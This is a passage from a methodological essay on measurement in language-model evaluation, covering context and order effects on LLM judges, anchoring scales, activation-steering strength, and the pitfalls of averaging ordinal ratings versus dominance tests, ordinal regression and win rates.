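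Wang and colleagues' results are about which answer is better, so they provide little evidence about intervals. The weighted average assumes that the steps from 1 to 9 are equal. Suppose a judge is certain that one reply deserves a 5, and is evenly split between 2 and 9 for another. The averages are 5 and 5.5. If the judge's scores only indicate order, their square roots are equally valid scores, but the averages become 2.24 and 2.21, which reverses the ranking.

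### The other texts in the batch

People's ratings of a text depend on which other texts they see. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci explained such effects as a compromise between two habits. People divide the distance from the lowest item to the highest into equal parts, one for each category, but they also tend to use every category equally often. The notes *theories of contextual judgement* give the formula:

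judgment = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The range value is the item's distance from the lowest item, as a fraction of the distance from the lowest to the highest. The frequency value is the item's rank, as a fraction from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In experiments, w is about 0.5.

Suppose moderators rate comments in two batches of six. Both batches include the same greeting, sneer and threat, with toxicities of 0, 4 and 10. The other three comments have toxicities of 1, 2 and 3 in the mild batch, and 7, 8 and 9 in the harsh one.

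| Comment | Range value | Frequency value, mild batch | Judgment, mild batch | Frequency value, harsh batch | Judgment, harsh batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sneer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Threat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sneer's score is twice as high among mild comments as among harsh ones. The greeting and the threat keep their scores, so no linear transformation can convert one batch's ratings into the other's. If the moderators relied on range values alone, a new batch could change only the zero and the unit of the scale, and anchor texts could correct for that. The frequency habit makes the change between batches nonlinear.

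Researchers have found these effects with lifted weights, the sizes of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of faces. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) extended the work to social judgment by having people rate imaginary students on their exam results.

The surrounding items may affect how similar items seem, as well as which category people choose. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often blue colours appeared changed which colours people called blue and, in a separate task without categories, how similar the colours seemed. If something similar happens with insults, asking raters to compare texts instead of scoring them would not remove the effect.

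An advantage of scoring each reply in a separate prompt is that the judge can't compare it with others in a batch. When judges score replies together, their scores can come to resemble ranks, as happened with Lyu and Thompson's fine-tuned Qwen model. An evaluator who needs batches can include the same reference texts, from across the whole scale, in each one. If the scores of those texts change from batch to batch, the scale has changed too.

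### The order of the questions

The Berkeley hate speech instrument starts with mild questions, about sentiment and respect, and ends with severe ones. *Rating the Raters* also tested nine language models with the order reversed, so that the question about genocide came first. Most models then rated more severely, but the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable.

For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a higher category were 1.84 times as large in the original order as in the reversed one. Reversing the order would cut a 50% chance to 35%, a change of 0.61 logits. The model had seemed 0.76 logits less severe than a rater at zero on the human scale, and the change is equal to most of that gap. Part of the model's apparently lasting leniency was therefore an effect of the questionnaire.

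The analysis estimated one change per model, so it can't show whether subtracting a constant would correct the effect for every comment and question. Keeping the order fixed is simpler and is enough for comparing chatbots with the same judge, but it doesn't make the scores comparable with those from a questionnaire in a different order.

### Context that changes the attribute

"You absolute idiot" can be affectionate from a friend who has just heard about a forgotten passport, and hostile from a stranger. If a platform defines toxicity by how people in a discussion take a comment, the comment's toxicity depends partly on the earlier messages. Under that definition, a judge that lowers its score from 0.7 to 0.1 when it is given the friends' conversation has detected a real difference. If the score stays at 0.7, the judge has missed that difference, as Perspective usually did. Vaugrante and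 Hagendorff's sentences also came without any conversation, so their judges' good results don't show that they can recognise banter.

The platform could instead define toxicity by the wording alone, for example to build a filter for a children's game. The conversation should then make no difference to the score, and a lower score for the friends would be a mistake. A researcher has to decide whether they are scoring the text alone or the text in its setting before calling any change in the score an error.

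Language and culture can change formality in the same way. A German writer has to choose between the familiar "du" and the polite "Sie", and a Korean speaker marks the level of politeness in the verb ending. English "you" doesn't make this distinction. A translator turning an English email into German therefore has to add a sign of formality that the original lacked, and the two emails may really differ in formality. Customs also differ within a language. Using a professor's first name is normal at some universities and presumptuous at others.

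An English email and a German email could each correctly score 0.7 for formality by the standards of its own language without being equally formal. To put the two languages on one scale, a researcher would need a link between them, such as bilingual readers who compare English emails with German ones.

The language of the judge's instructions can't make an answer better or worse. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same English answers, with instructions in English and in Korean. On Arena-Hard, changing the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 28.8% of the scores by more than 10 points with English instructions and 53.8% with Korean ones. This is a fault in the measurement, because only the judge's use of numbers changed.

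To check whether a context has changed a text's toxicity or the way the judge uses the scale, a researcher can add texts whose toxicity the context should not affect. For example, a judge could score the friends' insult, a bus timetable and a serious death threat, with and without the friendly conversation. If only the insult's score falls, the context has probably changed how toxic the insult is. If all three scores move, the judge is probably using the scale differently.

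### Anchoring a scale with known answers

What other people say about a question doesn't change how truthful a factual answer to it is. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) used this fact to test judges of systems in which several AI agents discuss a question. Each judge rated the same answer from 1 to 5 twice, once alone and once after seeing six other responses to the question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, their statistical model estimates that seeing six correct responses multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.9 for Mistral-7B and by 0.72 for Gemma-2-9B, so the same context raised one judge's ratings and lowered the other's.

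Seeing other responses can help a judge that doesn't know the facts, so hiding them is not always best. But if the judge sees the discussion behind only one of two systems' answers, the difference between their average scores may come from the judge.

Guerra and colleagues also checked the rating scale. They had four judges rate a correct and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt for reference.

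| Average rating | Without the reference | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |

Without the reference, a gain of one point is 63% of the distance from wrong to right, compared with only 30% when the reference is provided. One point is therefore roughly twice as large a share of that distance without the reference, even though the judges and the 1–5 range are the same. More than a quarter of the correct answers scored 3 or less without the reference.

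The ratings given with the reference make the judges look better than they are. The correct answer was identical to the reference, and the prompt asked how consistent the two were, so a judge only had to notice that they matched. Guerra and colleagues used these ratings to set the top and bottom of their scale, although the judges had scored all the agents' answers without a reference. The calculations behind the scale ran without problems, but the researchers point out that this doesn't show that the ratings measure truthfulness.

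Answers known to be right or wrong can fix the zero and the unit of a scale, but not the position of a half-true answer. To test that, a researcher could write answers that each make four claims, with zero to four of them true, and check whether the average rating rises in equal steps with the number of true claims. If it did so with and without the reference, and on both the 0–5 and 0–100 ranges, the ratings would be a good measure of the share of true claims, though readers may care much more about some claims than others.

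## Setting an intensity when text is generated

Developers use these scales to control new text as well as to score finished text. They ask a model to write an email at "formality: 5/7", or they give users a slider that changes how the model picks its words. An evenly marked slider suggests that going from 4 to 5 changes the text as much as going from 5 to 6.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes from layer to layer. Activation steering alters these numbers while the model is writing. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, describe a common method:

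1. Give the model two sets of prompts that differ in the attribute. For conciseness, they used 540 prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise".
2. Record the activations at one layer and average them for each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The result, the steering vector, points from one kind of text towards the other.
4. Divide the vector by its own length, so that its length becomes 1.
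5. While the model writes, add a multiple of the vector at that layer:

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

Here α is the steering coefficient, and a negative α pushes the text the other way.

The coefficient is a distance inside one model, so it has no unit shared across models. Kang and colleagues tested coefficients from 1 to 8 on Llama models and from 10 to 80 on Qwen models. The coefficient needed for a given effect also varies between directions in the same model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched 100 refusal-related directions in Gemma-2-2B for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. It was between 2 and 10 for 88 directions, and the other 12 did not produce that increase even at 20.

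Dividing the steering coefficient by the typical size of a layer's activations helps a little. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and stormy, expresses its coefficients this way. Even so, making a calm passage stormy was easier than the reverse.

### Why equal steps have unequal effects

Equal steps in the coefficient move the activations by equal amounts, but the model converts activations into next-word probabilities nonlinearly. Suppose an email can open with "Dear" or "Hey", and each unit of the coefficient adds 1 to the log odds of "Dear". As with win rates in paired comparisons, equal steps in log odds produce unequal steps in probability. One unit raises a 50% chance of "Dear" to 73%, but a 5% chance only to 13%.

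*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the combined probability of all words tied to the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering coefficient increases. The probability of most individual words rises and then falls as words more strongly tied to the concept overtake them. Where each peak occurs depends on the prompt, so a coefficient that suits one prompt can be too strong for another.

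Their experiments on eleven language models mostly showed the same S-shape. However, the curve gives the share of replies in which a judge detected the concept at all, so a coefficient that doubles the number of sad replies does not necessarily make the sad replies any sadder.

Moving a model's activations in a straight line may also be the wrong way to steer it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) moves them along a curve instead, and reports that this works best where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface.

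### When the text falls apart

Models rescale their activations between layers, so a steering vector with a large enough coefficient outweighs everything else in the activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the coefficient grows, the next-word probabilities eventually stop depending on the prompt.

Text usually becomes unreadable before that. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 20% did at strength 3 and 1% at strength 5. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of outputs at one layer as degenerate. This filtering is sensible, but the response curve then describes only the outputs that passed.

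Small coefficients also increase the model's prediction error. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the error grows with the square of the coefficient near zero, so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the added error.

Because the coefficients of different steering methods have no common unit, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares the methods at equal coherence. For each method, it searches for the coefficient at which the outputs reach a chosen average coherence, then compares how strongly those outputs show the trait.

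### A slider against a number in the prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built sliders that act on word probabilities instead of activations. Their system runs the model with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", and finds how much the phrase changes the log probability of each possible next word. It then scales that change:

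steered log probability = log probability without the phrase + λ × change due to the phrase

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its normal effect. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect, and negative values reverse it.

The researchers tested 35 style attributes on Qwen3-8B, steering up to three at once. They spread seven slider levels evenly over λ from −10 to 10 and compared the results with those from prompts such as "formality: 2/7". GPT-5.4 then rated the intensity of each attribute from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points the rating rose per level, where 1 would be a perfect match.

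| Attributes set at once | Numeric prompt | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All settings | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Based on the overall slopes, going from 1/7 to 7/7 raises the rating by less than 2 points with numeric prompts and by about 3.5 points with the slider. The slider had the steeper slope on 29 or 30 of the 35 attributes (the paper gives both figures). For "tense", the slope was 0.99 with the slider and 0.10 with prompts. For "friendly", it was 0.10 with the slider and 0.34 with prompts, and for "generous" the slider's slope was slightly negative. One slider step therefore changes the rating by about a full point for some attributes and by almost nothing for others.

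The comparison is imperfect because level 4 on the slider switches the attribute off, whereas "formality: 4/7" means a moderate amount. The slope also depends on how much λ changes per level, which the researchers chose.

A single slope also hides the shape of the response. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined the whole range, using GPT-5-mini as the judge, the effect grew until λ reached about 3.33 (level 5), and the last two levels added little. They limited the final slider to values from 0 to 3.

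In one study, 12 users matched an average of 3.61 out of 4 requested qualities with these controls, compared with 3.31 by prompting alone. This is good evidence that the controls are useful, but they could be useful even if the slider's steps were unequal, because users could read each draft and adjust the slider again.

### Formality in nine languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, steered Gemma-2-9B between formal and informal language. They built the steering vector from ten internal features that were more active for slang than for literal uses of the same words in English, Hebrew and Russian. The model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages at six coefficients from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal), and GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the completions from 0 to 1.

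The correlation between the steering coefficient and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Steering at an earlier layer gave a correlation of about −0.63 in the three languages used to build the vector.

These correlations show that the control works, but they are weak evidence that its steps are evenly spaced. Suppose the average formality at six evenly spaced coefficients were 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The average would not change across the first three coefficients, yet the correlation between coefficient and average would be −0.93. A correlation of −0.63 across individual completions means that a straight line in the coefficient accounts for about 40% of the variance in the ratings. The rest could come from curvature, differences between prompts, random variation in the text or errors by the judge.

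The averages suggest that steering equally hard in each direction had unequal effects. In a separate test with coefficients of −150, 0 and 150, unsteered English text scored about 0.42. Steering toward formality raised this to 0.62 and steering toward informality lowered it to 0.17, changes of 0.20 and 0.25. In German the changes were 0.17 and 0.28. A coefficient of 150 is beyond the range in which Kialy and colleagues consider the text reliably coherent. The vector may change the text more in the informal direction, or the judge may spread informal texts further apart, but we can't tell which from one judge's ratings. The judge's ratings also correlated much better with human ratings in English (0.77) and German (0.80) than in Hebrew (0.47) or Russian (0.37).

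### What a straight line shows

Zhang, Liu and colleagues call a slider better calibrated if its slope is closer to 1, but this is calibration to only one judge's ratings. Suppose four evenly spaced settings produce four emails, which one judge rates 2, 3, 4 and 5 for formality and another rates 2, 4, 5 and 5.5. The judges agree on the order, but plotting the ratings against the settings gives a straight line for the first judge and a curve for the second.

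A developer could straighten the line for the second judge by changing the coefficient behind each setting, but this would bend it for the first. If a slider's effect rises smoothly and steadily, a developer can make the line straight on the scale of any judge who ranks the outputs in the same order. A straight line is therefore evidence of equal steps in formality only if the judge's scale already has equal intervals, which a functional measurement experiment, for example, might establish.

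*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons instead of direct ratings. GPT-4 judged which of two sentences showed more of an attribute, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the version of Bradley–Terry scores used in chess. They then asked models to generate text at ten levels of intensity and measured how far the average ratings were from evenly spaced targets.

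On their anger scale, neighbouring groups of sentences are about 140 points apart. "I respect your opinion" is near 1,289 and "I'm quite upset about this" is near 1,572. A gap of 140 points means GPT-4 should pick the higher-rated sentence as angrier about 69% of the time, and human choices closely matched the percentages predicted from the ratings. People therefore notice equal steps on this scale about equally often. By this standard, describing the level in words, such as "a little bit angry", controlled intensity about as well as editing activations.

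A formula can replace the judge. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) asked models to make texts "slightly" or "much" more formal, and calculated formality from the mix of parts of speech. It treated "slightly" as a change of less than 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale and "much" as more than 0.5. Requests also covered length, vocabulary and reading difficulty, and each asked for changes to three of the four qualities at once. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median error along the requested direction was about 45% of the requested change, although some of this error is unavoidable because the model wasn't told how large a change "slightly" meant. Models also changed texts in ways that weren't requested. Llama-3.3-70B, which did best on this measure, typically moved texts in a direction about 46 degrees from the one requested. The formula always gives the same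 text the same score, but its intervals are equal only by definition.

### Aiming at a target score

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, let the user specify the score instead of the size of the push. They trained a small network to read a model's activations partway through an answer and predict the score that a reward model, ArmoRM, would give the finished text. If the prediction is too high or too low, the system adjusts the activations to reduce:

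(predicted score − target score)²

The push therefore weakens as the prediction nears the target, whereas ordinary steering keeps pushing in one direction.

Each test specified target scores from 0 to 4 for five attributes at once, such as 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The researchers counted how often the method fixed answers that had missed the targets.

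| Data set | Target scores in the prompt | Editing towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2.5–5.4% | 6.6–9.1% |
| Programming | 2.2–9.5% | 17.5–30.7% |

Editing outperformed numeric prompts in every test, but most answers still didn't match all five target scores. Matching five scores at once is harder than matching one, so these figures understate how well editing would control any single score.

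Checking whether a text matches the target score exactly doesn't require equal intervals, because equal scores stay equal under any order-preserving transformation, but comparing near misses does. With a target of 0.7, a text that scores 0.88 is closer than one that scores 0.5. If the scores only show order, their squares are equally valid. Squaring changes the target to 0.49 and the texts' scores to 0.77 and 0.25, which makes the second text closer. The squared error in the formula therefore assumes an interval scale even when the user only wants a single level.

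The meaning of a target score also depends on the scoring model and on the range used to normalise its rewards. An answer that ArmoRM scores at 0.7 could get 0.5 from another reward model that gives more weight to brevity. If rewards run from −2 to 8, a normalised score of 0.7 means a reward of 5, but if a developer raises the top of the range to 18, the same 0.7 means 12.

### Making a setting of 0.7 portable

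For "formality 0.7" to mean the same thing in two models, it has to refer to a position among texts rather than a coefficient. A developer could start with a common set of anchor texts, from casual messages to legal letters, each with an agreed position between 0 and 1. They would then have each model write emails at several coefficients, ask people or a judge linked to the anchors to place the emails among them, and fit a response curve. Suppose the averages are:

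| Model A's coefficient | Formality | Model B's coefficient | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 60 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 80 | 0.64 |

Model A reaches 0.7 at a coefficient of about 5. Model B levels off below 0.7, so its slider should show that value as unavailable instead of labelling the model's maximum as 0.7.

Anchors that are only ranked would be enough to match a single level across models. The developer could define 0.7 as "as formal as this particular email" and, for each model, look for the coefficient at which readers call its output more formal than that email half the time. But the developer couldn't say that going from 0.6 to 0.7 adds as much formality as going from 0.7 to 0.8 unless the anchors' positions came from an interval scale.

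Each curve would also hold only under the conditions in which the developer fitted it. The widget sliders lost much of their effect when three attributes were active, and the best coefficient changes with the prompt, so the developer should check the curve on new prompts and with other sliders in use. Outputs at the same setting also vary, so the developer could promise an average formality of 0.7 over many emails and should report how far individual emails usually fall from that average.

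## What goes wrong when ordinal scores are averaged

A developer who promises an average formality of 0.7 has to average scores. If those scores only rank the emails, replacing each score with its square root preserves the ranking but can change which of two models has the higher average. In some comparisons, though, the same model has the higher average however the categories are spaced, and a researcher can tell this from the ratings alone.

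### When the spacing can't matter

Suppose people rate 200 answers from each of three chatbots for helpfulness, from 1 to 5.

| Answers rated | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| 3 or higher | 85% | 70% | 89% |
| 4 or higher | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 10% | 35% | 25% |
| Mean rating | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.77 |

Model B gives more excellent answers than model A and more bad ones, and its mean score is slightly higher. But if the gap between a 4 and a 5 is only half as large as the other gaps, A has the higher mean, at 3.35 to B's 3.28 or so.

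The table also shows why. An answer with a rating of 4 is three steps above a 1, so a chatbot's mean depends on how many of its answers climb each step and how large the step is. If g₁ is the size of the step from 1 to 2, g₂ the step from 2 to 3, and so on, then:

mean of B − mean of A = −0.10g₁ − 0.15g₂ + 0.05g₃ + 0.25g₄

Each coefficient is B's share at or above a threshold minus A's. With equal steps of 1, the total, which is B's mean minus A's, is 0.05. But an ordinal scale allows steps of any positive size, so A's mean is higher if the first two steps are large enough, and B's is higher if the last two are. The sign of the difference is fixed only if no two coefficients have opposite signs. One group's mean is therefore higher under every order-preserving transformation exactly when its share is at least as high at every threshold and higher at one or more. This condition is called first-order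 stochastic dominance.

Chance can make the shares appear to cross. With 200 answers from each chatbot, B's lead at "4 or higher" is only one standard error. A's lead at "2 or higher" and B's lead at 5 are each more than three standard errors, so these two distributions do cross.

### Happiness, and the top of the scale

Economists who study happiness often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and then compare the average answers of different groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examined nine prominent areas of this research. In all nine, the groups could not be ranked without assuming how far apart the answers are, and plausible transformations of the scale reversed the standard results. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that groups use the categories in the same way.

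Psychologists also treat ordinal ratings as equally spaced. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which ask people to choose from a few ordered responses. Every article that analysed such ratings treated them this way. Liddell and Kruschke show that doing so can lead researchers to find a difference where there is none, miss a real one, or get its direction wrong. Averaging several ratings does not prevent these errors.

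Average ratings can rank two chatbots in the wrong order even when the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose readers perceive helpfulness on a fine scale and round it to a whole number from 1 to 5, so that everything above 4.5 becomes a 5. A steady chatbot's answers have a true average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while an erratic chatbot's have a true average of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 2. If both distributions are normal, the average ratings are 4.84 for the steady chatbot and 4.36 for the erratic one. The erratic chatbot is better on average, but the top category hides how good its best answers are, and collecting more ratings would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

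The dominance test doesn't detect this error, because the steady chatbot leads at every threshold. Dominance shows which group has the higher average rating, but to draw a conclusion about average helpfulness, a researcher must also assume that differences within categories don't outweigh the differences between them. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) checked a similar assumption for life satisfaction and happiness by comparing people's category choices with finer ratings. In three existing data sets, they found evidence against it for only 2 of 42 estimates. Such an assumption may be safer for satisfaction ratings than for scores of chatbots whose answers nearly all get a 5.

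### Evaluations of generated text

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied how often an experiment would detect a real difference between two text generators. They fitted ordinal models to existing human ratings, used these to simulate new experiments with 3 or 10 raters per text, and ran both an ordinal and an equal-interval analysis on each experiment. The ordinal analysis detected differences about as often with 50 texts as the equal-interval analysis did with 100.

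The ordinal analysis had an advantage, since an ordinal model had generated the data. The result also concerns only missed differences. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky went further in 2022, arguing that averaging Likert ratings can reverse the direction of raters' true preferences.

Researchers still treat ordinal data as if the intervals were equal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal intervals. Nearly half of the 319 were "non-parametric" tests, which many researchers consider safe for ordinal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one of each person's two ratings from the other before ranking the differences, so it treats a change from 1 to 2 as equal to a change from 4 to 5.

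Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data and so produce reversed effects. This criticism applies better to leaderboards that average ratings than to those, such as Chatbot Arena, that rank models by head-to-head votes. They rely on Liddell and Kruschke for the claim about reversals. In their own experiment, Katoch and colleagues corrected the results of a chatbot benchmark for the judge's preferences about answer order, length and model family. The correction reversed the order of roughly one pair of models in ten, but this shows the effect of biased judges, not of unequal steps between scores. How often unequal steps alone reverse a leaderboard's ranking is still unknown.

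The assumption that score categories are equally spaced is difficult to avoid completely. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a way to end an evaluation once the results are precise enough, warns that averaging ordinal scores may be unjustified and instead estimates the most probable category for each item. But it measures precision by dividing the width of the uncertainty interval by the maximum score, which again treats the categories as equally spaced.

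### The case for averaging anyway

In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord told a story about a professor who sells numbers for football jerseys. The first-year students complain that their numbers are too low. The professor objects that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway to test the complaint, arguing that the calculation works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

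The statistician is right, because the complaint is about the numbers themselves. Similarly, a developer can average a judge's scores to test whether a new prompt has changed them. Whatever kind of scale the scores form, a clear difference in the averages shows that the scores changed, but it doesn't show that the replies became less toxic.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, generalise Lord's point. They describe a party where guests got consecutively numbered raffle tickets and the winning number was 126. One guest checked whether it matched her ticket, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. She had used the number first as a label and then as a count. They argue that scale type depends on the question and on what else the researcher knows. They recommend analysing the data first, then checking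 whether the data could reasonably have the scale type that the conclusion requires.

This is good advice, but it doesn't justify every average. If the other steps on the scale are equal, the conclusion that B is more helpful than A holds only if the step from 4 to 5 is more than 0.8 times as large as each of them. That assumption needs support, even if the calculation isn't banned.

Velleman and Wilkinson also cite the statistician John Tukey, who objected to treating scale types as all or nothing. An instrument with small calibration errors doesn't have perfectly equal intervals, but reducing its readings to ranks would discard most of their information. Defenders of averaging can therefore argue that ratings only need to be approximately evenly spaced.

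Hand traces much of the dispute to different theories of measurement. Stevens's rules belong to the representational theory, in which numbers stand for relations between things. In the operational theory, the measuring procedure defines the attribute. A company could define helpfulness as the average score from one judge with one prompt, and then no other legitimate set of scores could reverse the result. Hand thinks such measures can be useful if everyone follows the same convention or if the scores predict something well. But a different judge or prompt would define a different attribute.

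(Hand's third theory, the classical one, is the theory behind Michell's objections.)

### How much bending a reversal takes

Tukey's argument raises a practical question: how far from equal would the steps have to be before a result changed? Kaiser and Lepinteur answer it by searching for the least curved transformation that reverses a result. The procedure is:

1. Keep the two ends of the scale fixed and let the steps between categories vary, provided that each stays above zero.
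2. Measure unevenness by the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value. This gives C, which is 0 for equal steps and 1 if the whole scale is a single jump.
3. Find the steps with the smallest C that change the sign of the difference.

Chatbots A and B have equal averages if the steps between successive ratings are 1.06, 1.08, 0.98 and 0.88, and making the steps more unequal in the same direction puts A ahead. The value of C is only about 0.05 here. The distributions of chatbots A and C also cross, because A has slightly more answers at "2 or higher". But chatbot C would lose its lead only if ratings of 3, 4 and 5 meant practically the same helpfulness, which would take a C value of about 0.64. Few people would accept that as a description of how raters use the scale.

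To find out which values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,268 people in Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They told half the respondents to treat the scale as linear and compared the two halves' answers. They also compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with their actual measurements, and had some respondents set sliders to show how they spaced the categories. The four estimates of C ran from 0.105 to 0.151, so the researchers call values up to 0.15 mild.

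They then reanalysed 72 economics papers on wellbeing, with 28,513 estimated effects. About 60% of the effects could change sign under some order-preserving transformation of the wellbeing scale, but only 18% could under a mild one. Mild transformations reversed almost none of the effects that the papers' conclusions relied on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Estimates based on scales with more categories were easier to reverse, so a judge that scores from 0 to 100 is not necessarily safer than one that scores from 1 to 5.

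The sizes of effects were much less robust than their signs. In studies that compared different people at one time, the ratio of the effect of unemployment to the effect of log income was about −2.4 when the steps between scores were treated as equal, but mild transformations of the scale could move it to between −3.3 and −1.3. Similarly, the finding that a new model is more helpful may hold under mild transformations even if the finding that it improved twice as much as the last one does not.

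This is the best evidence in defence of averaging, but the four methods disagreed about the shape of the curve, and each assumes some standard of equal spacing. Using height in centimetres, for example, assumes that each extra centimetre adds the same amount to people's impression of height. Fechner and Stevens disagreed about this kind of assumption.

The other weakness is that the respondents were people, and language models can distort a scale much more. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, models that rated gambling outcomes one at a time compressed them with exponents of 0.37 or less. On a scale from 0 to 10, undoing an exponent of 0.37 requires a C of about 0.27, and undoing one of 0.2 requires 0.44. If a toxicity judge compressed its scores as strongly, the mild range would be too narrow a test. However, this kind of compression makes the top steps larger than they look, so correcting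 for it would strengthen B's lead over A rather than reverse it.

The search shows how robust a conclusion is to uneven steps between categories. It still assumes that raters space the categories the same way for every chatbot, and someone has to decide which values of C are realistic.

### Ordinal regression

Liddell and Kruschke recommend estimating the spacing of the categories instead of assuming it. Ordinal regression, which Syiem and Velloso also recommend, does this by treating each rating as a rough report of a latent score. With A and B, it works roughly as follows:

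1. Assume that the latent helpfulness of A's answers is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the cutpoints between categories. A has 5% of its answers at 1, and 5% of a normal distribution lies below −1.64, so that is where ratings change from 1 to 2. The other cutpoints are −1.04, 0 and 1.28.
3. Keep the cutpoints and slide the distribution up or down until it matches B's ratings as closely as possible. The size of the slide is the difference between the chatbots, in standard deviations.

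Software estimates the cutpoints and the shift together. The categories can differ in width. Here a rating of 2 covers 0.61 units of latent helpfulness and a rating of 4 covers 1.28, although both widths depend on the assumed normal curve.

The simple version of the model fails for B, because matching its share of 1s requires sliding the distribution down by 0.61, while matching its share of 5s requires sliding it up by 0.90. Sliding a distribution without changing its width can never produce shares that cross, so the simple version assumes dominance whatever the data. Reporting only the fitted difference would hide the fact that B has more 1s and more 5s than the other chatbot.

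The model fits far better when B's answers can vary about twice as much as A's, and it then puts B about 0.3 units ahead on average. But Bond and Lang's criticism applies here, because when two normal distributions have different widths, some order-preserving transformation of the latent scale always reverses the order of their means. For example, the steady and erratic chatbots have true averages of 5.0 and 5.3. Replacing each latent score x with −e^(−x) keeps every answer in the same order but changes the averages to −0.008 and −0.037, which puts the steady chatbot ahead.

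Ordinal regression therefore estimates how far apart two groups are on a latent scale with an assumed distribution, usually normal or logistic. It does not assume that the categories are equally spaced, but it must assume the shape of the distribution to produce intervals at all, much as Rasch models must assume the shape of the error.

### Win rates

Instead of averaging ratings, a researcher can measure how often one chatbot's answer is better than another's. If we draw one answer at random from each chatbot, B's has the higher rating 44.5% of the time, A's has the higher rating 36.5% of the time, and the two tie 19% of the time. No order-preserving transformation of the ratings can change these figures. It is usually better to have raters compare two answers to the same prompt directly, because they can often pick the better of two answers that they would have rated the same.

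The procedure should account for judges that favour whichever answer comes first. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has the judge compare each pair in both orders, counts a win only if the verdict stays the same, and reports the unstable pairs separately. When one model wins nearly every stable comparison, the distances between Bradley–Terry scores mean little, so the benchmark relies on the ranking and head-to-head results.

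Recording how strongly a rater prefers an answer doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. *When Less Is More* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of models, reducing graded comparisons to wins and losses can produce a ranking closer to the true order.

A win rate counts every win equally, so it can favour a chatbot that is slightly better on most prompts and dangerously wrong on a few. With more than two chatbots, the result also depends on the opponents. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes one common summary, the Borda score, which is a chatbot's average probability of beating the others. Suppose X beats Y 55% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time and Y beats Z 80% of the time. The Borda scores are 57.5% for X and 62.5% for Y, so Y ranks first, but without Z, X would rank first because it beats Y more often than not.

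Any single ranking also assumes that the choices reflect one order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this for language models by checking whether any single set of scores could have produced the model's choices. The test doesn't assume a particular formula for turning score differences into win probabilities, only that the probability never falls as the difference grows.

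### Shares above a threshold

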